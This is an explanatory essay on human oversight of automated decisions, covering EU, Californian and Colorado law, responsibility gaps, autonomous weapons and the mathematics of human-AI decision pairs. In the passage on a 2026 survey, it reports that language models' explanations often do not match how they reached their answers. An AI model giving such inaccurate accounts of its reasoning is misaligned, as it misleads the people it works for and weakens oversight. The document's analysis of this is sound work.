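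Crootof and colleagues named power, information, judgement and time as the conditions for fairly holding a human responsible. California's test covers the first three but not time. A recruiter who gets through 200 applications in an hour has 18 seconds for each. The employer could argue that this recruiter meets the test, because it sets no minimum time, though one could object that nobody analyses an application in 18 seconds.

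A Californian business covered by the rules must either let people opt out of the automated decision or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn it. Job applicants may get neither because, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, the requirement does not apply to a tool that solely assesses an applicant's ability to do the job, provided that it works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A separate Californian bill, SB 947, as introduced in 2026, would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. The word "solely" again leaves open how much a manager has to contribute.

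### Oversight by design

The AI Act puts its main duties on the *developer* ("provider" in the Act), which builds a system, and others on the *deployer*, which uses it on people. Article 14, on human oversight, applies to high-risk systems, including software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or assesses claims for public benefits.

The first paragraph of Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The second states that this oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The developer can build safeguards into the software, specify safeguards for the deployer to adopt, or do both. For example, the developer might program the ranking software to block a rejection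 until someone has opened the file, or use the manual to tell the employer who should check the rankings and how.

The fourth paragraph lists what the overseers must be able to do. They must understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when it behaves strangely, and they must remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it in any particular case, and stop the system safely. The fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate.

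Only the rule on biometric matches requires anyone to confirm a particular result before acting on it. The rest of Article 14 concerns what people are able to do, so a human on the loop can satisfy it. If the warehouse company's software sent out rejections automatically while a trained recruiter watched and could stop it, the company might comply with Article 14 and still be taking solely automated decisions under the GDPR, which it would also have to obey. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But neither article requires the deployer to show that these people improve the system's decisions.

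Adding a person doesn't exempt a developer from Article 14, because the article is meant to equip that person. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and a system in a listed field can fall outside that category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work or improves something a human has already finished. This gives a developer a reason to describe its product as an assistant to a human decision-maker. The applicant-ranking software would still count as high-risk, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it uses their data to evaluate things such as their performance or behaviour.

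Companies don't have to comply yet. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys and lifts, they start on 2 August 2028. A stand-alone system already on the market before its date comes under the rules only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A vendor therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and avoid major changes afterwards, even if it would take a major change to fix the fault that lost the applicant her job.

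### A score seen is a score that mattered

Colorado has tried to make it harder to escape the rules by adding a token human. Its law on automated decisions, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. The law counts job applicants who live in the state as consumers. Unlike California, as Zweifel-Keegan points out, Colorado makes no exception for small businesses. Its law also covers software that only guides or assists a decision, but the output must "materially influence" the decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

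It is hard to know whether a score influenced a recruiter, who may not know herself. The rules that the state's Attorney General adopted on 19 November 2026 therefore presume material influence if the software produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision. The recruiter's employer must then prove otherwise. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text.

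The rules give the example of a hiring manager who looks at samples of the candidates' work, interviews them and sees the score that the AI gave each person. The presumption applies because she saw the score while deciding. Her employer can probably rebut it, but needs evidence of her review. Useful evidence would show that she independently analysed substantial information other than the score, had the time reasonably necessary to do it, and had the authority and expertise to reach her own view. A decision that went against the score also helps. If she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer has no evidence to rebut the presumption.

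An employer who does rebut it takes the decision outside the rules for covered software. Colorado therefore still rewards employers for adding a person, but has made the reward harder to get. How much harder was in dispute. In August, the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions of the standard. Under the first, an employer could point out that the manager never viewed the output, or that she applied a documented cut-off such as a minimum grade average. The second looked more at the manager's authority and independent analysis. The state chose the second version. According to the privacy-law blog Byte Back (2026), that version would make it easier for companies, given how they use these tools today, to argue that a tool fell outside the Act.

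The table compares how the laws would treat four ways of rejecting an applicant, assuming that the employer is large enough for California's rules.

| How the rejection comes about | EU, UK and California: is it an automated decision? | Colorado: is the software covered? |
|---|---|---|
| The software sends it | Yes | Yes |
| A recruiter approves it on the score alone | Yes | Yes, with little hope of rebuttal |
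| A recruiter sees the score, studies the application and is free to disagree | Normally no | Presumed yes, but the employer can rebut |
| A recruiter decides first and sees the score afterwards | No | No presumption |

The difference lies in the third row, which is how most employers would describe their own practice. In Colorado, the law covers the employer by default, and the employer has to produce records to get out. But those records can show that a recruiter had twenty minutes, a full file and permission to disagree even if she followed the score every time.

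A careful recruiter also can't help people whose applications never reach her. Suppose the warehouse company's software passes on the top 20 of its 200 applicants, and the recruiter spends an hour on each of those 20. The software alone rejected the woman ranked 180th, so the law has to look at that decision. Colorado's August draft covers this kind of screening. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, reports that under either standard the state would presume that an output materially influenced a decision if it narrowed the set of options or set a threshold.

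### Objections to the presumption

Employers disliked an October draft that applied the presumption if the manager had reviewed the output and her decision was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption would cover a trained reviewer who independently reached the same answer as an accurate tool, so employers would have less reason to pay for her review.

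Crenshaw is right about single decisions. Suppose half of all recruiters copy the score, and the other half judge for themselves and agree with it 85% of the time. After one agreement, the probability that a recruiter copies the score rises only from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.85), or 54%. After twenty agreements in a row, it is 1/(1 + 0.85²⁰), or 96%. A regulator looking for rubber-stamping would therefore learn more from a recruiter's record over a year than from the file on one rejection. But an employer who expects this check can tell recruiters to overrule the software now and then so that their records show some disagreement. In a yes-or-no decision, such overrides make the results worse unless more than half of them are right.

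In the adopted text that Staney quotes, reviewing the output is enough to trigger the presumption, and agreement is no longer required. This removes the phrase the Chamber objected to but widens the presumption. It now also applies to a manager who disagreed with the software, and it holds until her employer produces the evidence.

Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties under them, and for an estimate of what compliance would cost. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups made similar complaints about the timetable. The state kept the 1 January date but replied in a cover letter that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw answered that the letter doesn't define these words and isn't binding on anyone. That complaint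 is fair, because companies have to plan.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay called for stronger rules, and EPIC sent its lawyer Kara Williams to testify at the October hearing. A good argument for strict rules is that the employer holds the evidence. A rejected applicant can't find out how long a recruiter spent on her file, so she or the state could seldom prove that the score mattered, whereas an employer can easily keep a record. The state left the burden of proof with the employer.

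The dispute has few practical consequences for now, because a federal court has suspended enforcement. Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged the 2024 act, and the court's order of 27 April 2026 also covers any law that replaces it. Under the terms quoted by the law firm Proskauer, xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary block while the case continues, within 28 days after the final adoption of the rules. The state may not enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. If 19 November counts as final adoption, xAI has until 17 December. Staney describes the rules as adopted but not yet final, so the 28-day period may not have begun.

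Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that, under the order, violations during the suspension stay exempt from penalties and investigation even after it ends. An employer who ignores the law in January may therefore never be penalized for it. Once the suspension ends, only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and a company has 60 days to correct a violation. Fines under the state's consumer protection law can reach $20,000 per violation.

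### A second look after the rejection

A right to human review applies after a decision has gone against someone. It costs companies little, because they pay only for reviewing the cases that people contest. It also gives a job applicant a chance to respond to the actual reasons for the decision, which a careful recruiter involved beforehand may not offer.

An applicant has to know the reasons for a decision to respond to it. Colorado requires the employer to send her an explanation within 30 days, including the part that the software played. Under an August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, the employer would have to do more than cite its internal standards. If the software had inferred an applicant's social class from her job history and address, and this had counted against her, the explanation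 would have to name the inference and the data behind it. The warehouse company would likewise have to tell its applicant that the software had wrongly classified her as unemployed.

She can then ask the employer for more information, which it must supply within 15 days, or for a human review, which it must confirm within 10 days and finish within 45. Suppose the company rejects her on 1 March 2027 and takes all the time allowed. Its letter arrives on 31 March, she requests a review the next day, and the reviewer finishes on 16 May, eleven weeks after the rejection. By then the warehouse has probably filled the job, though a bank could still grant a loan after the same delay.

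Under the rules that Staney quotes, AI "may not assist" in this review. A reviewer might be more accurate with the software, but the rule makes sense if the aim is a fresh judgement, because a reviewer who starts from the same score may well repeat the same mistake. Crenshaw objected that the October draft prescribed too much here, and that the statute requires only a trained person with the authority to override the decision. The applicant can have wrong facts in her record corrected, such as an entry that lists her as unemployed, but the law does not let her correct a score or a prediction.

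A right of review also works only if people use it. If one rejected applicant in twenty asks for a review, and those the software misjudged are no more likely to ask than the others, even a perfect reviewer will correct only one wrongful rejection in twenty. Mistakes in an applicant's favour never reach the reviewer, because nobody contests a job offer and the better candidate who lost the place has no way of knowing about the scoring error.

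## The case from ethics for a person who is answerable

A statute can require a human reviewer without explaining why the reviewer should be human. Even if software decided claims as accurately as a clerk, gave true reasons for its decisions and corrected its own mistakes, some people would object to leaving it in charge. They might say that nobody would be to blame when it did harm, that nobody would really control it, or that a person deserves to be judged by another person. Answering these objections would require people in different places. An engineer or a general can take the blame and exercise some kinds of control from far away, but only someone who looks at the individual case can listen to the person in it.

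### Harm with nobody to blame

A *responsibility gap* is a harm caused by a machine for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people divide responsibility for ordinary objects. If someone burns her house down while using a candle in the normal way, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The operating manual, written or merely understood, determines which of them is responsible. It describes what the object will do and so gives the user control over it.

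No manual can do this for a machine that keeps learning in use. Matthias imagines lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have known what the lifts had learned since it installed them. Nor could it have removed the errors in advance, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. The argument runs as follows:

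1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. When a machine goes on learning in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control everything it does.
3. Such machines will therefore cause some harms for which it is unfair to hold anyone responsible.

This does not imply that a person should approve the machine's decisions. Matthias rejects that remedy for another of his examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He points out that if an expert could check every such program, nobody would need the programs. He also thinks society cannot give up learning machines, so morals and law will have to adapt.

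Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that this gap in responsibility is a reason not to use autonomous machines, at least in war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who could be charged in the pilot's place.

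The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. And the more it learns from experience, the less its choices are theirs, much as parents do not answer for what their grown children do. The commander sent the weapon out, but it chose the target. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people might pity. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully and understand too little to bear the blame themselves. His argument adds a premise about war:

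1. A war is just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. Nobody can fairly answer for the deaths that a sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses to cause.
3. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

The first premise rests on respect for the enemy. Sparrow writes that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The second premise does not cover the weapons that existed in 2007, which he likened to artillery whose shells may land off target.

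### Commanders, companies and blank cheques

One reply is that people chose to build and use the machine. A commander who knows that a weapon may pick the wrong targets is responsible for taking that risk, and a company is responsible if it hides the risk. Matthias accepts that a lift maker might be to blame for failing to warn its customers. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later article in the same journal as Sparrow's, goes further and denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle.

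This reply deals with carelessness but is weaker when everyone has been careful. Suppose the weapon passed thousands of tests, its makers disclosed the remaining risk, and the commander used it only where the law allowed. If it then bombs the surrendering soldiers, she is responsible for having run a small and perhaps reasonable risk, whereas a pilot who chose to bomb them would be responsible for a massacre.

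Institutions can cover part of the gap with money. A legislature can make the lift company compensate the executive whether or not it was at fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that this kind of liability requires only a fairly simple form of causal control, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. But someone must have enough power to make the company pay, and better predictions would not give them that power. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

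Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", by which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This largely answers the complaint that it is unfair to blame the commander, since she has agreed to it. It does less for the relatives of those killed, whom Sparrow thought entitled to the reasons for the killing as well as the name of someone responsible. An officer who signed the check months earlier has no reasons to give for a particular bombing.

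The remaining gap is in blame for harms that careful people could not foresee. Its importance depends partly on how often such harms occur. Sparrow accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents in war, but he objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody to blame. If an autonomous weapon caused unforeseeable deaths less often than shells go astray, his exception for accidents might cover it, unless a death is worse when a machine selected the target than when a shell went astray.

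Adding an operator helps only if she can see what is about to happen and prevent it. Otherwise she becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Sparrow noticed a version of this problem in the case of a fighter pilot who shoots down an aircraft because an AI display marked it as hostile. The pilot makes the final decision, but that decision depends on the display being right.

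### Control without approving every step

An operator whose whole task is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop, yet she controls very little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use this example to separate presence from control. By the time they wrote, campaigners and diplomats widely agreed that weapons should stay under *meaningful human control*, but they had no detailed account of what the phrase meant. The two philosophers supplied one, based on theories of when people are responsible for their own actions. Their argument can be put like this:

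1. People can fairly answer for what a system does only if it is under meaningful human control.
2. A system is under such control only if it responds to the relevant human reasons, and some person understands it and accepts responsibility for it.
3. Anyone who wants people to remain answerable must therefore design the system, and the organization around it, to meet both conditions.

The first condition is *tracking*. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, and it must still do so if the facts are different. A system that checks a target for children must report them if, and only if, they are there. In one experiment, an image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies, apparently without error, by looking at the background, because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow. It failed to track the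 difference between the animals even when its answers were right, since it would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects.

A plan for unemployment benefits in Nevada is a good test of both. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes how an AI tool would read the hearing transcript and evidence, then recommend that the state approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and, if she agreed, sign and issue it. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

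To check tracking, someone would have to alter the cases and see how the tool's recommendations change. Suppose a claimant left her job because her employer ignored a gas leak, and the law counts this as a good reason. The recommendation should change if the transcript says instead that she left out of boredom, but not if she tells the gas-leak story in poor English. If the tool got most cases right only because successful claimants tend to submit longer statements, it would be relying on length instead of the reasons that matter in law. The referee cannot discover this from one file, however carefully she reads it. Someone has to test the tool on many altered files before she sees any files.

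Tracing could fail even if everyone involved were conscientious. The referee knows that she signs the ruling and that the claimant may rightly complain to her, but she may not know which kinds of case the tool gets wrong. Its engineers may know this and assume that referees will catch the errors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split with weapons. The programmers know the weapon's limits but leave the responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. This creates a responsibility gap because no single person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

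Nevada could narrow the gap by training referees on the tool's known failures, though five minutes may be too short for them to use what they learned. The plan also has the state's employment department investigate whenever a referee disagrees with the tool. These investigations could expose faults in the tool, but could also discourage referees from disagreeing.

The account has limits. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and gets the illegal attack she wanted, has meaningful control over it. She is a war criminal, and she is clearly the person to prosecute. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this result because they are defining control, not good conduct. They also leave others to decide whose reasons a system should follow and how reliably it must do so. They do not refute Matthias either. If nobody can understand a learning machine well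 enough to know what it might do, the machine fails the tracing condition. The sensible response is then to limit the situations it can encounter, just as they suggest separate lanes for driverless cars that cannot safely deal with cyclists.

### Weapons as the hard case

Much of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about when a person must decide. Some critics want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it starts. Others think commanders keep enough control if they follow proper targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the second group that a person can have control without deciding shortly before the attack, but they doubt that commanders understand the weapons well enough. Before launching one, a general would have to judge how accurate it is, whether it can follow the law in that particular place, and how likely civilians are to be there.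 She would also need to know whether her staff could switch it off in time and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

US policy does not specify when a person must exercise judgement. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve each strike, so a commander can exercise judgement by choosing the area, hours and type of target, then letting the weapon find individual targets itself. Whether that is enough depends on what counts as "appropriate", which can differ between a missile-defence system at sea and a drone over a town.

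Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a United Nations treaty on conventional weapons. According to a Human Rights Watch survey that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote, nine states had called for a ban by November 2015, and the Red Cross saw broad agreement that people should keep control of a weapon's critical functions. In 2023 the treaty's members gave an expert group until the end of 2026 to draft the elements of an agreement. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

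In 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the US government disagreed over who should set limits on the use of Anthropic's model Claude. The company wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, arguing that the designation was retaliation for its speech. The government argued that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

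Both sides can appeal to the tracing condition. A developer usually knows its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, and if it supplies the model for a use it considers unsafe, it shares the blame for what follows. But a commander can hardly answer for a weapon whose behaviour a company can change without involving her. A contractual ban would keep one company's model out of autonomous weapons, but the military could build them with another company's, and someone would still have to make sure that the commander understood the weapon she was launching.

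### Being judged by another person

The argument from respect does not depend on the machine making mistakes. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticize the common view that human judgement is so flawed that machines are bound to improve on it. Decisions about people, they argue, involve special emotional and moral considerations. A full version of the argument has four steps:

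1. An institution that makes a weighty decision about someone should treat her as a person who can explain herself and is owed reasons.
2. This takes a decider who can understand her explanation, give reasons and show mercy when the usual rule would be cruel.
3. A machine cannot do these things.
4. A person should therefore make the decision.

Many governments accept something like this conclusion. *The right to human decision*, a study of their policies, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed some form of a right to a human decision.

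Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that such a right is justified, at least against the state. He begins with a case that seems to support it. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the error came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it. Huq accepts that this was troubling but denies that a general right to a human decision is the remedy.

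He first questions whether a human decision is more respectful. A claimant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who is in a hurry and may dislike her, and she might find a machine less humiliating. She also can't count on a human official to give reasons, since police stop people in the street and courts refuse to hear appeals without explaining why. And nobody has a right to mercy, by definition.

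Huq's other objection is that human review can add errors, as the radiologist's overrides did in hospital A. His real example involved a simple set of rules instead of AI. After the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines non-binding in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities did too.

He thinks letting only rejected people appeal does not remove the problem, because those who appeal may be the people with money and education rather than those with the best case. He would rather have officials test and repair the whole system, and give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". If the background check confuses people with similar names, fixing it helps everyone it would have wrongly flagged, including those who would never have appealed.

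Huq argues persuasively that a hurried official does not guarantee respect. This shows that hearings must be done well, which costs money, but it does not justify dropping them. His point about mercy is weaker. A prisoner has no right to a pardon, but abolishing pardons would still deprive her of the chance that somebody might relent. Huq also makes a large exception for decisions that call for ethical or otherwise morally charged judgements, which he would not let machines make. A defender of human decisions could accept his whole argument about routine eligibility checks and still say that many of the decisions people care most about fall under this exception.

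### What people say they want

Research on public attitudes partly supports the argument from respect. For *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues (2020) held five three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in late 2019. After an introduction to AI, the participants discussed hypothetical systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and assisting law enforcement. For each scenario they compared three systems, some more accurate and others easier to explain, appeal or oversee.

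The workshop participants thought AI was good at mechanical tasks but largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgements. They also valued what the researchers call *negotiability*, the ability to go beyond the formal criteria and work around the system. For example, a benefits clerk might accept a late form because the claimant was in hospital. The workshops show what reasons people give, but 60 participants are too few to show how common each view is.

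The participants were also judging the AI of 2019. Current language models can read a claimant's explanation and respond to circumstances that standard forms don't cover, so the third step of the argument is harder to defend as a claim about ability. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans to choose between three equally accurate kinds of AI. The first could not explain its decisions. The second explained them truthfully but reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and the third reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would. A clear majority preferred the humanlike reasoner in 5 of 16 areas, including bail, military targeting and the allocation of medical resources. When asked in more detail about driverless cars and kidney transplants, most participants called accuracy essential.

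The survey did not offer a human decider, so it cannot show that people would be content with a machine. It does suggest that people want a human decider partly for reasoning they can follow, which a machine might one day supply. Keswani and colleagues warn that current models' explanations often do not match how the models reached their answers. A machine could give a true and sympathetic explanation and still have nothing to lose if it was wrong, and those who think a decider must be answerable will find this the more lasting objection.

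### A queue that may not reject anyone

The question of who is answerable for a decision also arises in humanitarian aid. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model that decides which households get help first when there is not enough for all. Aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in 2025, and Nowak argues that at this scale there is no manual alternative to ranking by software. The model ranks households and builds a queue for human review, but it "may not reject anyone on its own". A person judges the cases, can veto the model's choices, and sets how much each criterion counts. This person can also read the weights to check why a household ranks where it does.

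This is one laboratory's design rule, not a law, and the model has so far learned only from an artificial population. But the rule responds to all three ethical arguments. Under it, a person is answerable for a refusal, someone understands and adjusts the criteria, and somebody could hear a family's explanation.

If reviewers work from the top of a queue and the money runs out, the households at the bottom get nothing, even though no person has considered their cases or decided to reject them. The same happens to the job applicants whose files never reach the recruiter.

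Some families at the bottom of the queue will be there by mistake. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that ranked households by mobile-phone data to find the poorest 29%, and missed 53% of the people it was meant to reach. For the rule to protect such families, reviewers would also have to open some files from the bottom of the queue, and a family that had heard nothing would need a way to ask for its file to be read before the money ran out.

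## The case from performance for people and AI deciding together

Supporters of the argument from performance claim that people and AI fail on different cases, so a good way of combining their judgements can perform better than either alone. For example, when a model ranks families for aid, a reviewer who opens a file from the bottom of the queue may find a family that the model ranked too low. On the next file, the model may be right where she would have been wrong. Supporters don't have to believe that anyone deserves a human decision, or even that the person is as good as the AI.

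*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a group of people can outperform its best member when its members divide the work to suit their strengths. The aim for a person and an AI is likewise synergy, meaning that together they do better than either would alone. Augmentation, meaning that they do better than the person would alone, is not enough, since the radiologist in hospital C achieved it just by copying the AI.

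Online moderation shows why people and software might make different errors. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey, uses the running example of a forum that receives far more messages than its moderators can read, so software has to do most of the sorting. But a message can be ironic or refer to something that happened outside the forum, and a moderator may understand it when the software misses the meaning. Better language models will catch more of the irony, but they still can't use facts about outside events that they haven't been given.

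### How much there is to gain

Suppose a person and an AI judge the same 1,000 cases. Both are right on 700, only the person on 100, only the AI on 150, and neither on 50. The person is therefore right on 800 cases and the AI on 850. Someone who always knew which of them to believe when they disagreed would be right on 950.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) calls the share of cases that only the person gets right the "opportunity", here 10%, and the share that only the AI gets right the "risk", here 15%. A perfect choice between their answers beats the better of the two by the smaller of these shares. This maximum gain depends on how much their errors overlap as well as on their accuracy. If the person had also failed on every case that the AI got wrong, the two could still have scored 800 and 850, but choosing between them could not have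 improved on the AI's 850. If they had never failed on the same case, a perfect choice would have scored 1,000.

In practice, nobody chooses perfectly. Let a be the share of the person's unique successes that survive into the final decision, and b the share of the AI's. If the final decision follows both when they agree, the number of correct decisions is

700 + 100a + 150b.

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the pair scores 880 and beats the AI. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, it scores 835, which is better than the person but worse than the AI. To get above 850, the pair needs

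100a > 150(1 − b).

The left side counts the AI's errors that the person corrects, and the right side counts the AI's correct answers that she overturns. She must therefore overrule the AI more than one and a half times as often when she is right as when she is wrong.

The pair that scored 835 did no better than chance at judging when to follow the AI and when to follow the person. Choosing the AI's answer at random in 70% of disagreements would also keep, on average, 70% of the cases only the AI got right and 30% of those only the person got right. Whatever percentage is used, the average score from choosing at random stays between 800 and 850.

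A better AI is harder for a person to improve on. Suppose an update lets the AI solve 80 of the 100 cases that only the person used to get right. The AI alone now scores 930, and the limit is still 950. If the final decision still loses 20% of the cases that only the AI gets right, it loses 30 cases, and the person can make up at most 20. A reviewer who improved the old system's results would make the new system's results worse unless she overruled the AI much more selectively.

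### Eight ways a decision can turn out

Campagner and colleagues describe each case with three digits, for the person's own judgement, the AI's output and the final decision. Each digit is 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so 101 means the person was right, the AI was wrong and the final decision was right. They call the eight possible combinations *reliance patterns*. The table gives the count of each pattern for the two pairs above.

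| Pattern | Campagner and colleagues' name | Pair scoring 880 | Pair scoring 835 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Beneficial reliance | 700 | 700 |
| 110 | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | Beneficial self-reliance | 60 | 30 |
| 100 | Detrimental over-reliance | 40 | 70 |
| 011 | Beneficial over-reliance | 120 | 105 |
| 010 | Detrimental self-reliance | 30 | 45 |
| 001 | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
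| 000 | Detrimental reliance | 50 | 50 |

Some of the terms are confusing. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" means that a person replaces her own wrong answer with the AI's correct one, which most people would call taking good advice.

As before, X is the truth, H the person's own judgement, A the AI's output and F the final decision. *Human correction* holds if

Pr(A ≠ X | F = H ≠ A) > 1/2.

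The vertical bar means "given that". In words, the person must be right in more than half of her overrides, as in hospital B, so that pattern 101 is more common than 010. *Algorithmic correction* is its mirror image:

Pr(H ≠ X | F = A ≠ H) > 1/2.

When the final decision sides with the AI against the person, the person must be wrong more than half the time, which means 011 (only the person is wrong) must be more common than 100 (only the person is right).

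The better pair meets both conditions, because it is right in 60 of the 90 cases in which it sides with the person and in 120 of the 160 in which it sides with the AI. The worse pair is right in only 30 of the 75 cases in which it sides with the person, so human correction fails. It is right in 105 of the 175 cases in which it sides with the AI, so algorithmic correction holds, which explains why the pair still beats the person working alone.

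Campagner and colleagues prove that if the final decision matches the shared answer whenever the person and the AI agree, synergy occurs exactly when two conditions hold, human correction and algorithmic correction. A pair that beats its more accurate member also beats the other, so human correction is enough when the AI is more accurate, and algorithmic correction is enough when the person is.

People also sometimes abandon an answer that they and the AI share. In a yes-or-no decision this helps if both were wrong and hurts if both were right. Synergy in general requires that

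Pr(101) − Pr(010) > Pr(110) − Pr(001) and

Pr(011) − Pr(100) > Pr(110) − Pr(001).

The right side is the net number of correct answers lost when the person changes shared answers. Suppose the person in the better pair changes 45 shared answers, making 40 correct ones wrong and 5 wrong ones correct. The net loss of 35 exceeds the pair's 30-case lead over the AI, and the pair's score falls to 845.

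These conditions differ from *appropriate reliance*, which many designers aim for. Campagner and colleagues define a person as relying appropriately if she usually accepts the AI's answer when only the AI was right, and usually rejects it when only she was right. In the example, this means a and b must both exceed one half. But a = 0.55 and b = 0.6 meets that standard and gives 845, which is worse than the AI alone. A person with a = 0.4 and b = 0.9 accepts the AI's answer in most of the cases where only she was right, yet the result is 875 because she seldom overrules a correct answer. A hospital that grades its doctors on appropriate reliance could therefore reward doctors who do worse with the AI than others it marks down.

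### The broken leg

In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a justified override. A formula predicts from a professor's habits and personality that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight. Someone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction, however accurate the formula has been, because the formula doesn't take the injury into account.

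A *broken-leg case* occurs when a person rightly departs from a formula, usually because she knows a decisive fact that the formula doesn't include. Human correction improves on the formula only if the exceptions people spot correctly outnumber those they imagine. A parole officer who is sure that a prisoner is an exception may have noticed something real, or he may just have liked the man's manner.

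Whether a person can know of a broken leg that the formula misses depends on what information each has. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) distinguishes four possibilities. The person and the formula may have entirely separate information, the same information, or partly shared information, or one may have everything the other has and more. If the formula has everything the person has, she may still interpret it better, but she can't add a fact it lacks.

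One reply is to add the missing fact to the formula, as Dawes and colleagues suggest for doctors' bedside observations. This works for common facts, since a hospital can easily add a box to its forms for recent surgery. It works less well for rare ones, because past records contain too few examples to learn from and nobody can anticipate them all. An AI that reads the full medical notes needs fewer boxes, but it can't use what a patient mentions if nobody writes it down.

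### Deciding after the AI's advice

In the most familiar design, the AI gives its answer and the person decides. She can use anything she knows, so a fact such as a broken leg can change the decision.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that access to an AI never makes a perfect reasoner less accurate on average. Such a reasoner gives the AI's advice exactly the weight that its new information deserves, which may be none. She gains less when that information overlaps more with her own, and the most that any advice can add shrinks as her expertise grows.

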